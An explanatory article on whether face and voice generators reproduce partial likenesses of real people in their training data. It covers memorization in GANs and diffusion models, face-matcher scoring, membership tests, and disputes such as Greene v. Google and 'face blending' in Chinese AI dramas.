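# Whether partial likeness reconstruction harms people in training data

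## What does it mean for a generated face or voice to resemble someone in the training data?

Generative models are computer programs that train on a large collection of examples to produce new images, sound or text. A model trained on photographs or recordings of people can produce faces and voices that belong to no real person. Some of these still look or sound like a training subject, a real person whose image, voice or record is in the data. An output is a partial likeness if it shares some identifying features with a real person without copying any one photograph or recording. Researchers, companies and the people concerned disagree about how often training produces partial likenesses, how many are coincidental, and whether they harm anyone.

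Part of the commercial appeal of a generated person is that there is no real one to ask or pay. When the design company Icons8 launched a library of 100,000 generated faces in 2019, it wrote in *Generated Photos*, "None of these people is real!" For a later set of full-body pictures, Icons8's *100,000 humans that don’t exist* promised "No likeness rights" and "No model releases required" (model releases are forms people sign to allow the use of their photographs). But the training data for the 2019 faces consisted of 29,000 portraits of 69 human models, according to PetaPixel's *This Company is Giving Away 100,000 AI-Generated Portraits for Free* (2019). Fashion brands now have a strong financial reason to use generated images too, since they cost at least 90% less than a photo shoot, according to Reuters' *Fashion's AI era* (2026).

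In *This Person (Probably) Exists*, Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021) tested whether generated faces really belong to nobody. They trained StyleGAN, a face generator from Nvidia, on sets of 40,000 to 80,000 photographs from VGGFace2, a research collection with many pictures of each person. They then printed generated faces beside training photographs of the person each face most resembled. The researchers wrote that some faces "merely bear resemblance" to that person, while others "strongly share idiosyncratic features" with one individual, although no photograph in the set is the same picture.

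The software that paired faces with people had to pick one of about 8,600 names for every face, however poor the fit, so the pairing alone proves little. The claim of resemblance depends on how alike the pictures look side by side. The experiment did not involve the Icons8 library, so it does not show that any face in that library resembles one of the 69 models.

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image, and the discriminator scores how likely an image is to be a real photograph. Training adjusts the discriminator to better separate real photographs from generated images, and adjusts the generator so that its images score more like photographs. After many rounds, the generator's output looks like a photograph of a person. Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn, in *This Face Does Not Exist...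 But It Might Be Yours!*, studied a later version, StyleGAN2, which Nvidia trained on 70,000 face photographs. They gave it a fresh list of 512 numbers to make each new face. It did not look up a stored picture, but everything it had learned about faces came from those photographs.

### Four degrees of closeness

The top of the scale is verbatim memorization, in which a model reproduces a training item almost exactly. Webster and colleagues mention a generator called GLO that did this with some of its training images.

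At the next level down, the output shows the same person in a new pose. There is no original to compare it with, because nobody took such a photograph. A friend of the training subject would mistake it for a picture they had not seen before. Webster and colleagues saw many of the faces from the StyleGAN experiment as training subjects in different poses.

Some outputs share only a few features with a person. A Chinese commercial model who goes by Qihai (七海) says that in March 2026 she found her own face, closely copied, on a character in an AI-generated short drama. Later she kept finding faces in AI dramas and advertisements that had her proportions and even her facial mole, and that looked like her at first glance but not quite like her on inspection. *AI短剧频频被指“融脸”* (周, 2026), a China National Radio report, calls the practice behind such faces *ronglian*, or "face blending". Qihai suspects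 that the source is an AI model trained on her pictures, but she has not been able to prove it. The head of AI production at a film company told 周 that if only one feature of a face resembles yours, there is no standard for saying it is yours.

The weakest resemblance comes from general patterns learned from everyone, such as where eyes sit, how skin catches light, and what a forty-year-old tends to look like. A face generated mainly from these patterns slightly resembles many people. Miller (2023) notes in *AI Hyperrealism* that face generators lean toward the most common statistical properties of their training data, which favours average features. Some viewers of Chinese AI dramas told the Beijing Evening News (北京晚报, *AI短剧“千人一面”为哪般*, 2026) that they could tell the characters apart only by their clothes. An expert at the Beijing Science Center told the paper that training data lean toward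 attractive faces and that producers pick conventional-looking results, so the faces drift toward an "aesthetic average".

Partial likeness covers the two middle degrees. The border between them is vague, and so is the lower limit, because nobody has fixed how many features a generated face must share with a person's face to resemble that person rather than a general type. A distinctive feature, such as a mole in the same place, can count for more than a nose, jaw and hairline that thousands of people have.

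The same scale applies to voices. A model might replay a recording, speak a new sentence in unmistakably one speaker's voice, borrow that speaker's pauses and cadence at a different pitch, or just sound like a radio host. In *Greene v. Google* (2026), the former public radio host David Greene alleges that the male voice in Google's NotebookLM, a tool that turns documents into podcast-style conversations, mimics his "delivery, cadence, and persona". These traits are closer to shared features than to a copied recording.

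### How software compares two faces

People disagree about resemblance, so researchers measure it with face recognition systems, often called matchers. A matcher first converts each photograph into a list of numbers called a face embedding. The four open-source matchers that Tinsley and colleagues used produce lists of 128 or 512 numbers. No single number represents the nose or the chin. Training adjusts the matcher so that photographs of the same person produce similar lists and photographs of different people produce dissimilar ones.

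The matcher then reduces the two lists to a single score. A common choice is cosine similarity. For embeddings a and b it is

sim(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

where ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score runs from −1 to 1, and identical lists score 1.

A face recognition system treats two faces as the same person when their similarity score exceeds a chosen value, called the match threshold. Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, set theirs in the usual way. They scored pairs of photographs known to show different people and chose the value that only 0.1% of the pairs exceeded. That percentage is the false match rate (FMR), the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly treats as matches. They took the 0.1% figure from guidelines for automated border control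 by Frontex, the European Union's border agency. For one matcher, EdgeFace, the threshold was 0.2316.

Suppose a generated face scores 0.31 against a photograph of Anna and 0.19 against one of Ben, both of whom are in the training data. With the threshold at 0.2316, the face matches Anna but not Ben. About 999 in every 1,000 pairs of different people score below 0.2316, so Anna's score is unusually high for two different people, even though the scale goes up to 1. If an engineer raises the threshold to 0.35 to get fewer false matches, the same picture no longer matches Anna.

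Scores and thresholds from one face matcher can't be applied to another. MegaMatcher, a commercial system that Tinsley and colleagues tested, has a false match rate of 0.0001% at a threshold of 72. For two real faces that they examined closely, the nearest generated faces scored 9, an eighth of the threshold. Other matchers report distances, so a smaller number means a closer resemblance.

A match also means something different when the face is generated. Engineers calibrate a matcher's threshold on photographs of real people, where "is this the same person?" has a right answer. A generated face is not a photograph of anyone, so a match with Anna means only that the face is about as close to hers as the system requires of two photographs of one person. Matchers also weigh resemblance differently from people, because developers train them to disregard pose, expression and other things that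 vary from photograph to photograph. In 华龙网's *北漂女演员身陷AI融脸"罗生门"* (2026), an article on a Chongqing news site, a Beijing advertising actress surnamed Feng says that an AI drama's heroine has her mouth, nostrils and ears. She was struck most by a few strands of hair that fell at the same angle as in a portrait she had posted. A matcher would give that detail little or no weight, though it may be the best clue that someone used the portrait.

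### Three questions about a resemblance

MIT Technology Review's *AI fake-face generators can be rewound to reveal the real faces* (2021), an account of the work by Webster and colleagues, moves in two sentences from faces that resemble people in the training data to the possibility of exposing "the identity of those individuals". That step involves three separate questions: whether the resemblance came from the training data, whether anyone can recognize the person, and whether that person is harmed or wronged. The answers can differ, as the Greene case illustrates.

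Greene had not heard of NotebookLM until a former colleague wrote to ask whether he had licensed his voice to Google, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. The colleague added, "I'm probably the 148th person to ask this." Greene told the Washington Post, in remarks that TheWrap repeated, that hearing the NotebookLM voice was like listening to himself.

The origin of the voice is in dispute. Gizmodo reports that the lawsuit cites a forensic firm whose tests gave 53–60% confidence that the voice was Greene's, on a scale where anything above 50% counts as relatively high. The head of the firm concluded that Google had trained the model on Greene's voice. Google says the voice comes from a professional actor it hired and paid. With scores this close to 50%, the voice could easily belong to an actor who happens to sound like Greene. If Google is right, the people who recognized Greene heard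 a real resemblance that did not come from Greene's recordings.

Identity leakage is the other case, where identifying features of a training subject appear in the output because that person was in the training data. This causal link is hard to establish from outside. ITV News' *Meet Tilly Norwood, the AI-generated actress facing backlash in Hollywood* (2025) reports that Briony Monroe, a Scottish actress, told reporters many people had asked her whether Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated "actress", was based on her. The company behind the character told STV News (*I believe my face was used to create an AI actress*) that it had not used Monroe's image in any way and that the likeness was coincidental. The public cannot check either account. Even a high matcher score does not prove leakage, since Borsukiewicz and colleagues found generated faces that scored above the threshold against people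 whose photographs were not used in training.

A face can also come from the training data without anyone recognizing it. Webster and colleagues' method works only for someone who already has other, labelled photographs of the people in question. A stranger who sees the generated face does not learn from it whose face it is. People who do compare the pictures may disagree, as they did over Feng. So many commenters argued over whether the heroine looked like her that she said she suddenly no longer knew what she looked like.

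Harming someone is also different from wronging them. A harm makes a person worse off, for example by costing them work or reputation, while a wrong violates what others owe them, whether or not they end up worse off. Qihai says that the drama that copied her face made her character ugly and unpleasant. Viewers who take such a character for her may think less of her wherever the face came from, so the harm does not depend on training. Whether someone is wronged might depend on it a great deal. Icons8 said that its 69 models had signed releases for the training photographs. If a generated face looked like one of them, the resemblance would come from training and friends might well recognize the model, but the complaint that nobody had asked permission would be much weaker than Qihai's.

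### How this differs from deepfakes

The maker of a deepfake sets out to depict a particular person, either by supplying photographs or recordings of them or by asking for them by name. *The AI Mia Goth selfie is proof of the internet's celebrity obsession* (Fear, 2026) discusses one example, a fake selfie of the actress Mia Goth. When a partial likeness arises from training, by contrast, the user may have typed only "model with a mole on her face" and may never have heard of the person the result resembles.

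周 explains that the victim of a face swap can compare their own photograph with the video as evidence, because the swap carries over the features of one original image. A blended face has no clear original, and a person who sees themselves in one can seldom trace it back to the training material.

Some faces fall between the two. A worker in the AI drama business told 华龙网 that studios commonly generate a few characters and then blend in a celebrity's face, altering the features if the result is so close that the software rejects it. He said the client usually obtains permission before the broadcast. 北京晚报 reported that producers also use photographs of real people as a fixed reference, because otherwise a heroine's eyes may change shape halfway through an episode. The finished face may share only a few features with anyone, like a partial likeness from training, but somebody chose the person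 and the features came from a reference photograph.

A viewer cannot tell from the finished video alone which of these two routes produced a resemblance, or whether it is a coincidence. Feng asked the drama's makers for the instructions they had used to generate the heroine. They denied using Feng's portrait and refused to share the instructions, calling them confidential. They said they had shown the material to the video platform, which had found no infringement. They then sued Feng for damaging the company's reputation, and in August 2026 they gave the heroine a different face.

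## How do one person's features end up in a new image?

StyleGAN draws a face in a single pass, but most recent research on how training pictures shape new ones concerns diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in many small steps. *Localizing Memorized Regions in Diffusion Models via Coordinate-Wise Curvature Differences* (Kim and Lee, 2026) calls them the dominant approach to generating high-quality images. They are also easier to analyse, because mathematicians can work out exactly what a perfectly trained diffusion model would do, which is copy its training pictures. Real models mostly don't, and the ways they fall short of perfect training explain how pieces of real people get into new faces.

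### Removing noise step by step

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to every pixel of a photograph. The noise level, σ, varies from one round to the next. At a low σ the photograph looks grainy, and at a high σ nothing of it is visible. A neural network called the denoiser then estimates the original photograph from the noisy one. The program squares the difference between the estimate and the original at each pixel, adds up the squares, and adjusts the network to make the total smaller. It repeats this for every photograph and at every noise level.

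To generate a picture, the program gives the denoiser pure noise with no photograph underneath, and the denoiser outputs an estimate of a clean picture. The program moves the noisy picture part of the way toward that estimate, which leaves a little less noise, and then repeats the process. Early steps determine the broad layout, and later steps fill in the detail. Many large systems do all of this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it at the end.

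### A perfect denoiser only copies

Suppose the training set contains N pictures, x₁ to x_N, and the denoiser has reached the lowest possible training error. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is the average of all the originals that could lie under the noise, each weighted by how probable it is. For a noisy picture y, that gives

D(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_N x_N,

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖² / 2σ²), and the weights add up to 1. Here ‖y − xᵢ‖² is the squared distance between the two pictures, the sum of their squared pixel differences. Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, give the formula for a process that also shrinks the pictures as the noise grows. The version above leaves the shrinking out.

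If a training set consists of portraits of Anna, Ben and Carla, and a noisy picture is at squared distances of 2, 4 and 6 from their portraits, then at σ² = 1 the three exponentials are e⁻¹, e⁻² and e⁻³, or 0.368, 0.135 and 0.050. Dividing each by their sum, 0.553, gives the first row of weights below.

| | Anna (2) | Ben (4) | Carla (6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ² = 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| σ² = 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
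| σ² = 1, with five copies of Ben's portrait | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.05 |

At σ² = 1 the estimate looks like a multiple exposure, two-thirds Anna with a faint Ben and a fainter Carla. At σ² = 0.25 it is almost entirely Anna. The blend fades as the noise falls and is gone from the finished picture.

The steps also reinforce one another, as Kamb and Ganguli (2024) describe in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*. Moving toward the estimate brings the noisy picture closer to Anna's portrait, which raises that portrait's weight and makes the next move toward it stronger. Whatever noise it started from, the process ends at a single training picture. A perfectly trained diffusion model could therefore produce only verbatim copies, never a partial likeness.

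### What repetition does

If the training set contains Ben's portrait five times, its exponential counts five times. At σ² = 1, this raises Ben's share of the estimate from 0.24 to 0.62, which is larger than Anna's even though the noisy picture is closer to hers. Repeating a picture m times has the same effect as reducing its squared distance by 2σ² ln m. For five copies at σ² = 1, the reduction is about 3.2, which lowers Ben's squared distance from 4 to 0.8. At σ² = 0.25, the reduction is only 0.8, and Anna's share would still be larger from the same starting distances. Repetition therefore matters most in the early, noisy steps, which have already moved the picture toward Ben by the time the noise is low.

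Experiments confirm this for real models. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) trained a model on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles, after repeating 64 of the pictures between 2 and 800 times. Of the 50,000 pictures the model generated, 16,605 were copies of one of those 64. In a similar test, *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a model copied the repeated pictures but still generated new ones from the rest of the data.

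An actor's publicity shot may appear on hundreds of websites, so a program that collects pictures from the web can gather it many times. More often, a collection contains different photographs of the same person. These experiments did not test that case, but the formula suggests that five different photographs of Ben, each at squared distance 4, would together get the same weight as the five copies, 0.62. Their average would keep what the photographs share, mostly Ben's face if he holds a similar pose, and blur the clothes and backgrounds. A perfect denoiser would then settle on one of the five photographs. A real one that stops short of that might keep the face and fill in the rest from elsewhere.

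### Why real models blend

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) describe three kinds of explanation for why real models don't simply copy their training images: limits on the network's capacity, side effects of the training procedure, and the network's design. They add that nobody yet understands how the three interact.

A network with too few adjustable numbers cannot store every training picture, so its size affects whether it copies them. Buchanan and colleagues made artificial data from a known set of clusters and compared two hypothetical models of the same size. One stored as many training pictures as it could hold, and the other had learned the clusters. They proposed that a real model learns to copy when the storing model has the lower training error. Using this rule, they predicted the size at which a model would start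 to copy, and their experiments closely matched the prediction.

Training time also affects copying, because models learn to make new pictures before they learn to copy old ones. Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, tested this on strings of symbols built by fixed rules. After 4,000 passes through the data, more than 95% of their largest network's outputs were copies. Their smallest network reached barely 10% after 100,000 passes. Stopping training in time gives a model that has learned the rules and copies little.

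Kamb and Ganguli's theory explains the effect of network design in convolutional networks, which compute the change to each pixel only from a small window of pixels around it. The network therefore computes the weighted average separately for each window. The window around the left eye can match Anna's portrait while the window around the jaw matches Ben's. Neighbouring windows overlap, so their contents have to fit together, but distant windows can match different people's faces. The result is a mosaic of patches from different training pictures.

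The theory's simplest example has two training pictures, one all black and one all white. A perfect denoiser could produce only those two. According to the theory, a denoiser limited to windows of 3 × 3 pixels could produce any picture in which every pixel is black or white and matches the majority colour of the window centred on it. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with image size. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers had long treated the narrow windows as a technical shortcoming and had not connected them with creativity.

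To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli gave their formula and a trained network the same starting noise and compared the two pictures. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, the formula typically accounted for 90% or 96% of the pixel variation in the network's faces, depending on the type of network. For the network that drew the more orderly faces, the best-fitting version of the formula takes each patch from the same position in a training picture, so eyes come from eyes and mouths from mouths. The patches are wide in the early steps and shrink to less than about five pixels across by the end, which is still up to a sixth of the picture's width.

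On this account, most generated faces would slightly resemble many training subjects, and a face would resemble Anna in particular if several neighbouring patches happened to come from her portrait. But the test used thumbnails and networks without attention, a component common in larger generators that lets distant parts of a picture influence each other. When Kamb and Ganguli compared their formula with a network that has attention, using CIFAR-10 pictures, the typical figure fell to 77%, compared with 48% for the perfect denoiser. The network often seemed to form a coherent object from the predicted mosaic. Attention could make a generated face's eyes and jaw fit together, though the comparison does not show whether they would match those of one real person.

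### Two models, no shared pictures, the same face

If a generated face depended on particular training photographs, a model trained on different photographs should produce a different face. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, using CelebA portraits at 80 × 80 pixels. They removed near-duplicates, trained two networks on sets with no picture in common, and started both from the same noise. They repeated this with sets of different sizes.

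When two networks were each trained on their own set of 1 to 100 pictures, each reproduced its training pictures almost exactly. With 1,000 pictures per set, the outputs still resembled a training picture but were distorted in places. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly the same face, and that face no longer resembled the closest picture in either set.

This is the best evidence that a generated face can come from general patterns in many faces. A training subject who found herself in such a face would have trouble blaming her own photograph, because a model trained without it drew almost the same picture. But the researchers compared pixels, and a face matcher might have found likenesses that this missed. They also split the collection by photograph, and CelebA contains many pictures of the same celebrities, so one person could have been in both sets. Some starting points also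 led the two networks to different faces. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one person's data can change what training produces, would give each person a guarantee, whereas this experiment shows what happened in most of the cases the researchers looked at.

Two later works found that models' outputs became biased toward their training data before the models copied any of it. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) also describes models trained on separate CelebA sets. As training went on, the models' outputs became less like each other's and more like their own training pictures. This began while each model's error on unseen pictures was still falling, so the usual warning sign of copying had not appeared. The paper's proposed explanation is that a model learns the coarse structure of a picture in much the same way from any data, while the finer features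 depend more and more on the particular pictures it was trained on. *Beyond Sample Copying* (2026) reports the same kind of bias in state-of-the-art models. As training continued, their generated pictures became more like both training pictures and unseen ones, but the resemblance to the training pictures grew faster.

Fine features often distinguish one person from another. If they are also the ones that depend on particular photographs, a generated face could have a generic layout but a real person's eyelids. Neither work tested this on people's identities.

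### Copied parts in a new picture

Some models copy one region of a training picture and generate the rest. *TACO* (2026) calls this local memorization, as opposed to global memorization, which reproduces a whole training picture. It notes that a copied region can keep its composition while its colours and textures change.

Di, Lu and colleagues (2025) present a test for partial copying in *Demystifying Foreground-Background Memorization in Diffusion Models*. Their program separates the main subject from the background in both a generated picture and a training picture, then compares the whole pictures, followed by each part. It then classifies the result as a copy of the whole picture, of the foreground only, of the background only, or no copy. The researchers make this distinction because copying an identifiable feature may do a lot of damage, while copying the colour scheme behind a person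 does little.

Di and colleagues applied the test to Stable Diffusion 1.4, a widely studied text-to-image model, using 500 prompts that earlier researchers had already linked to copying. They generated 20 pictures per prompt, and the outputs of a single prompt often matched several different training pictures, up to 17 in total. They then tried existing repairs that switch off or remove the parts of the network most responsible for copying. These worked well against copies of whole pictures, but the model still copied foregrounds. Because the prompts were chosen this way, the experiment is little help in estimating how often an ordinary prompt leads to copying.

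A single output can also combine several sources. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) shows a generated picture with a tattoo from one real photograph and hair from another. Standard similarity scores miss such blends because no match covers a region as large as the foreground or background, but people can easily pick out the sources when they see the pictures side by side. The researchers speculate that other outputs combine much subtler fragments from many more pictures, which could make the sources effectively impossible to trace. If they are right, one would expect Qihai's difficulty in proving where the blended faces came from.

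Kim and Lee propose a way to find copied regions without searching the training data. Copied regions barely vary from one output to the next, while the rest of the picture changes freely. Their method estimates this variation pixel by pixel from the shape of the model's learned probability distribution. Low variation can also come from the prompt, for example when it asks for a black background. They therefore subtract the result for a less closely fitted model, such as the same model without the prompt, and treat what remains as a sign of copying. In tests on Stable Diffusion, their method located copied regions better than the previous one.

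### Whose picture gets copied?

In the formula, a training picture dominates the estimate when no other training picture is close to the noisy one. *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) turned this into a rule about thin coverage. The rule uses the number of training pictures expected to fall inside a ball of fixed size around a point in the space of all possible pictures. If that number is far above one, the model can blend them. If it is far below one, the ball is probably empty, and any output that heads for that region will end up at an isolated training picture.

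They trained models on random samples of CIFAR-10 and of CelebA, with the CelebA images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels and converted to grey. For each training picture, they measured the average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours and checked how often the generated pictures closest to it were copies. More isolated pictures were copied at a higher rate. Larger training sets lowered the rate overall and weakened its link with isolation. Portraits of people in hats varied more than portraits without hats, and the model copied them at a higher rate.

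Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues tested whether models memorize unusual examples first, and seem to have found the opposite. They trained a model on 10,000 CelebA portraits and used the collection's 40 labels, such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", to estimate how typical each portrait was. At intervals during training, they generated 50,000 pictures and recorded when a copy of each portrait first appeared. Copies of portraits with common features appeared earlier.

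Merger and Goldt asked what share of the outputs near a portrait copy it, while Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues asked how soon at least one copy appears among all the outputs. The definition of a copy does not explain their different results. Both teams counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest, although Merger and Goldt also tried other cut-offs.

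Suppose a model generates 1,000 faces whose nearest training picture is a very ordinary portrait, and 10 of them copy it. Suppose it also generates 10 faces whose nearest training picture is a portrait of a woman in an odd hat, and 3 of them copy it. The ordinary portrait has more copies, so one of them will probably turn up first, but the rate of copying is thirty times higher for the woman in the hat (30% versus 1%). Only about 5% of CelebA portraits have hats, and Merger and Goldt note that their model produced correspondingly few pictures near them.

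The findings are compatible and probably both true, but nobody has shown this by counting both quantities in one model. The two teams also measured rarity differently. A portrait with common labels can still have pixel values far from those of other images if its background is strange. Merger and Goldt varied the size of the training set while keeping the training time fixed, whereas Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues compared different moments in the same training run.

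For partial likeness, the more useful result may be what happens before whole pictures are copied. In their experiments with strings, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues measured how often a model repeated fragments of its training data beyond what chance would produce:

λ = (P − P_fair) / (1 − P_fair),

where P is the share of generated fragments that also occur in the training data and P_fair is the share to expect from a model that follows the rules without copying. If chance alone would give 20% and the model reaches 36%, λ is 0.16 / 0.80 = 0.2. This excess appeared before the model reproduced any complete string, and it was largest for the most common fragments. In the portrait experiment, too, the faces drifted toward common features before copying began.

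A model at this stage mostly produces the bland faces that viewers of AI dramas complain about, and their common features don't identify anyone. A person with an unusual feature has more reason to worry, because few training photographs resemble hers. The model will rarely generate a face close to hers, but when it does, it has few other photographs to blend with hers. This is an inference from experiments on whole images, and a direct test would have to track individual features of known people.

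### Steering the generator

So far the starting noise has decided which training pictures matter. In practice users also steer the generator, usually with a text prompt, and engineers call this conditioning. In the formula, the average then includes only the pictures that fit the prompt. Suppose that of the three portraits, only Carla's has a caption that mentions a mole. Without a prompt, her weight at σ² = 1 was 0.09. With the prompt "woman with a mole", it is 1, even though the noisy picture is closer to the other two portraits. Merger and Goldt make the general point that conditioning leaves fewer training pictures to draw on, which thins the coverage and makes copying more likely.

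Most text-to-image systems then strengthen the prompt's effect with a technique called classifier-free guidance. At each step the network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program combines them as

g × (estimate with prompt) + (1 − g) × (estimate without prompt),

where g is greater than 1. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, analysed what this does when the network has fitted a prompt and its paired picture very closely. At the first step, the estimate without the prompt is roughly the average of all the training pictures, and the estimate with the prompt is already close to the paired one. The combination exaggerates whatever sets that picture apart from the average by a factor of g. If the average jaw is 10 units wide and the paired person's is 11, then g = 3 gives 10 + 3 × (11 − 10) = 13. The exaggerated estimate feeds into the next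 noisy picture, which both later estimates start from, so the prompt comes to influence even the estimate that does not use it. If the two estimates both arrive at the paired picture in the last step, the exaggeration vanishes and the output is a copy.

A prompt can only bring out the features of a training subject whose picture shaped the generator. Some face generators take an identity as input, which lets researchers make many pictures of the same invented person. That input can also bring in the features of someone whose picture did not shape the generator. Borsukiewicz and colleagues call the first case training-data leakage and the second identity-space leakage. They argue that earlier work on identity leakage looked mainly at the generator's training pictures and left the identity input largely unexamined.

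Suppose a company trains a generator to turn face embeddings into faces, using no photograph of Anna. If someone then computes Anna's embedding from a holiday picture and feeds it in, the output will have some of her features, because the generator has learned from other people how embeddings correspond to faces. Doing this on purpose is close to making a deepfake. But the embedding can also come from real people without anyone choosing Anna. Some generators learn from labels identifying the real person in each picture. Others take their identities from the embedding space of a face recognition system trained on photographs of real people.

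Arc2Face, one of the systems that Borsukiewicz and colleagues describe, uses such a space. Its makers applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which a set of points varies, to the embeddings of a face recognition system. They then sampled new points along those directions and used a diffusion model to draw a face for each. A sampled point need not belong to a real person, but the sampling doesn't prevent it from landing near a real person's embedding. VIG-Face, another system, tries to prevent this by constructing invented identities that stay apart from the real ones.

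An audit that compares a generator's outputs only with its training pictures would miss Anna in the holiday-picture case. To find her, the auditor would also need to know whose faces went into the embeddings or labels that steer the generator, and these may come from another developer's data.

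## Do generated faces match people in the training set?

Since 2021, several teams have looked for training subjects in a generator's output by generating thousands of faces and using a face matcher to compare them with the training photographs. Most did not also compare the generated faces with similar photographs from outside the training set, which would help separate leakage from ordinary resemblance. The work from before 2025 is partly outdated because much of it tested GANs, but later audits have reused its methods.

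### Average distances

In 2021 Tinsley and colleagues tested StyleGAN2 against its 70,000 training photographs, the FFHQ collection from Flickr. By their account, each photograph shows a different person. They generated 70,000 faces and dropped every picture that any of five matchers failed to process, which left 57,094 photographs. They then made 28,547 pairs of two real faces and 57,094 pairs of one real and one generated face. They reasoned that if identifying features had passed from the photographs into the generated faces, a real and a generated face should on average be more similar than two real ones.

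The five matchers gave conflicting results. The table ranks them by how well they told people apart in a separate test on 12,004 photographs of 333 people.

| Matcher (by accuracy) | Change in average score when one face is generated | Generated faces are |
|---|---|---|
| MegaMatcher | −0.048 (similarity) | no closer or farther (not significant) |
| ArcFace | −0.054 (distance) | closer |
| face_recognition | +0.008 (distance) | farther |
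| SphereFace | −0.068 (distance) | closer |
| FaceNet | +0.013 (distance) | farther |

Tinsley and colleagues concluded that identity leaks but that only some matchers detect it. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference, because the most accurate matcher detected no leakage, while the two that detected some, ArcFace and SphereFace, ranked second and fourth. The researchers guessed that these two detected it because both compare faces by the angle between their embeddings.

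The design has a more basic problem. If every generated face were an exact copy of a different training photograph, pairing faces with photographs without regard to resemblance would put, on average, only one of the 57,094 copies next to its original. That one match would barely change the averages.

For matchers that use cosine similarity, a little algebra shows what the averages do register. Scale every embedding to length 1, and let r be the average embedding of the real faces and g that of the generated ones. The average similarity of randomly chosen pairs is then

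real with generated: r · g  real with real: r · r,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Individual faces have dropped out. If r has length 0.2, two real faces have an average similarity of 0.04. Generated faces that vary less than real ones cancel each other out less when averaged, so g is longer. If it has length 0.3 and points the same way, the average similarity rises to 0.06, although no generated face resembles anyone in particular.

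The sampling probably did make the generated faces less varied. StyleGAN2 converts its random numbers into an internal code, w, and a setting called truncation, ψ, pulls that code toward the average code, w̄:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄).

At ψ = 1 the code is unchanged, and at ψ = 0 every face is the average face. Tinsley and colleagues chose 0.5, a common compromise between quality and variety, which moves every code halfway to the average. Even without leakage, this could produce the shift that ArcFace and SphereFace showed. Whether it did is unknown, because they used only one setting, and halving the spread of the codes need not halve the spread of the embeddings. A narrower spread alone also doesn't explain why the generated faces were farther away under two other matchers. For those matchers, the generated faces may differ from photographs in some systematic way that outweighs the effect of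 the narrower spread.

Tinsley and colleagues set ArcFace's threshold so that one in 1,000 pairs of real faces falsely matched, and found that pairs of a real and a generated face matched 6.6 times as often. They concluded that if Facebook used such a matcher to find fake profile pictures, people in the training data would be 6.6 times as likely to be falsely matched as people outside it. This inference is weak because all the real faces in both kinds of pair came from FFHQ, so the comparison included nobody outside the training data. The researchers had photographs of 333 people outside the training data, but used them only to rank the matchers.

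### Testing for a person without their training photographs

Webster and colleagues did include people outside the training set. Their paper, also from 2021, showed generated faces side by side with training subjects and tested whether a particular person was in the training set. The test doesn't require any of the photographs that trained the generator. For example, a company that received a face generator from a competitor could check which of its own customers were also in the competitor's data.

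The tester starts with a list of names, 8,631 in the main experiment, and trains face recognition software on other photographs of those people. The generator then produces twice as many faces as there are names, 17,262 in all, and the software gives each face the name that fits best. If the faces were spread evenly, each name would come up twice, so names that come up much more often probably belong to training subjects. Webster and colleagues flagged names that came up more than twice under a loose cut-off and more than 20 times under a strict one.

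They reported precision and recall for each experiment. Precision is the share of flagged people who were in the training set, and recall is the share of people in the training set whom the test flagged. The table gives their results for StyleGAN at the strict cut-off, with head counts calculated from the percentages.

| People in training set | Photographs | Flagged | Correct | Precision | Recall | Precision of guessing |
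|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 69 | 17 | 24.6% | 56.7% | 0.35% |
| 58 | 20,000 | 74 | 30 | 40.5% | 51.7% | 0.67% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 59 | 41 | 69.5% | 36.9% | 1.29% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 49 | 37 | 75.5% | 16.8% | 2.55% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 28 | 12 | 42.9% | 2.7% | 5.1% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 21 | 3 | 14.3% | 0.3% | 10.2% |

With 220 people in the training set, three out of four people the test flagged as being in the set were in it. With 880, three out of 21 were, and picking 21 people at random would have found about two.

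Part of this collapse comes from the strict cut-off. A generator that drew only its 880 training subjects, all equally often, would show each one in 17,262 / 880 = 19.6 faces, just short of that cut-off. With 30 subjects, each would appear in about 575. The loose cut-off avoids this problem, but its precision at 880 subjects was still close to guessing, at 12.5%.

Treating 880 as a safe number would be wrong. The researchers repeated the test with CASIA-WebFace, another collection of photographs from the web, and LSGAN, a cruder generator with about a tenth as many adjustable numbers. With 220 people in the training set, the strict cut-off flagged 20 names for LSGAN, all of them correct. The test did worse than guessing for StyleGAN on the same photographs.

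Having many people in the training set also protects only those with about as many photographs as everyone else. In a second experiment, Webster and colleagues combined 2,000 people who had 20 photographs each with a small group who had 300 each. When this group numbered 80, it made up under 4% of the people but more than a third of the photographs. The strict cut-off flagged 32 names, and 18 of them belonged to the 80, a precision of 56% compared with 0.93% for guessing. The other 2,000 blended in with people who were not in the training set.

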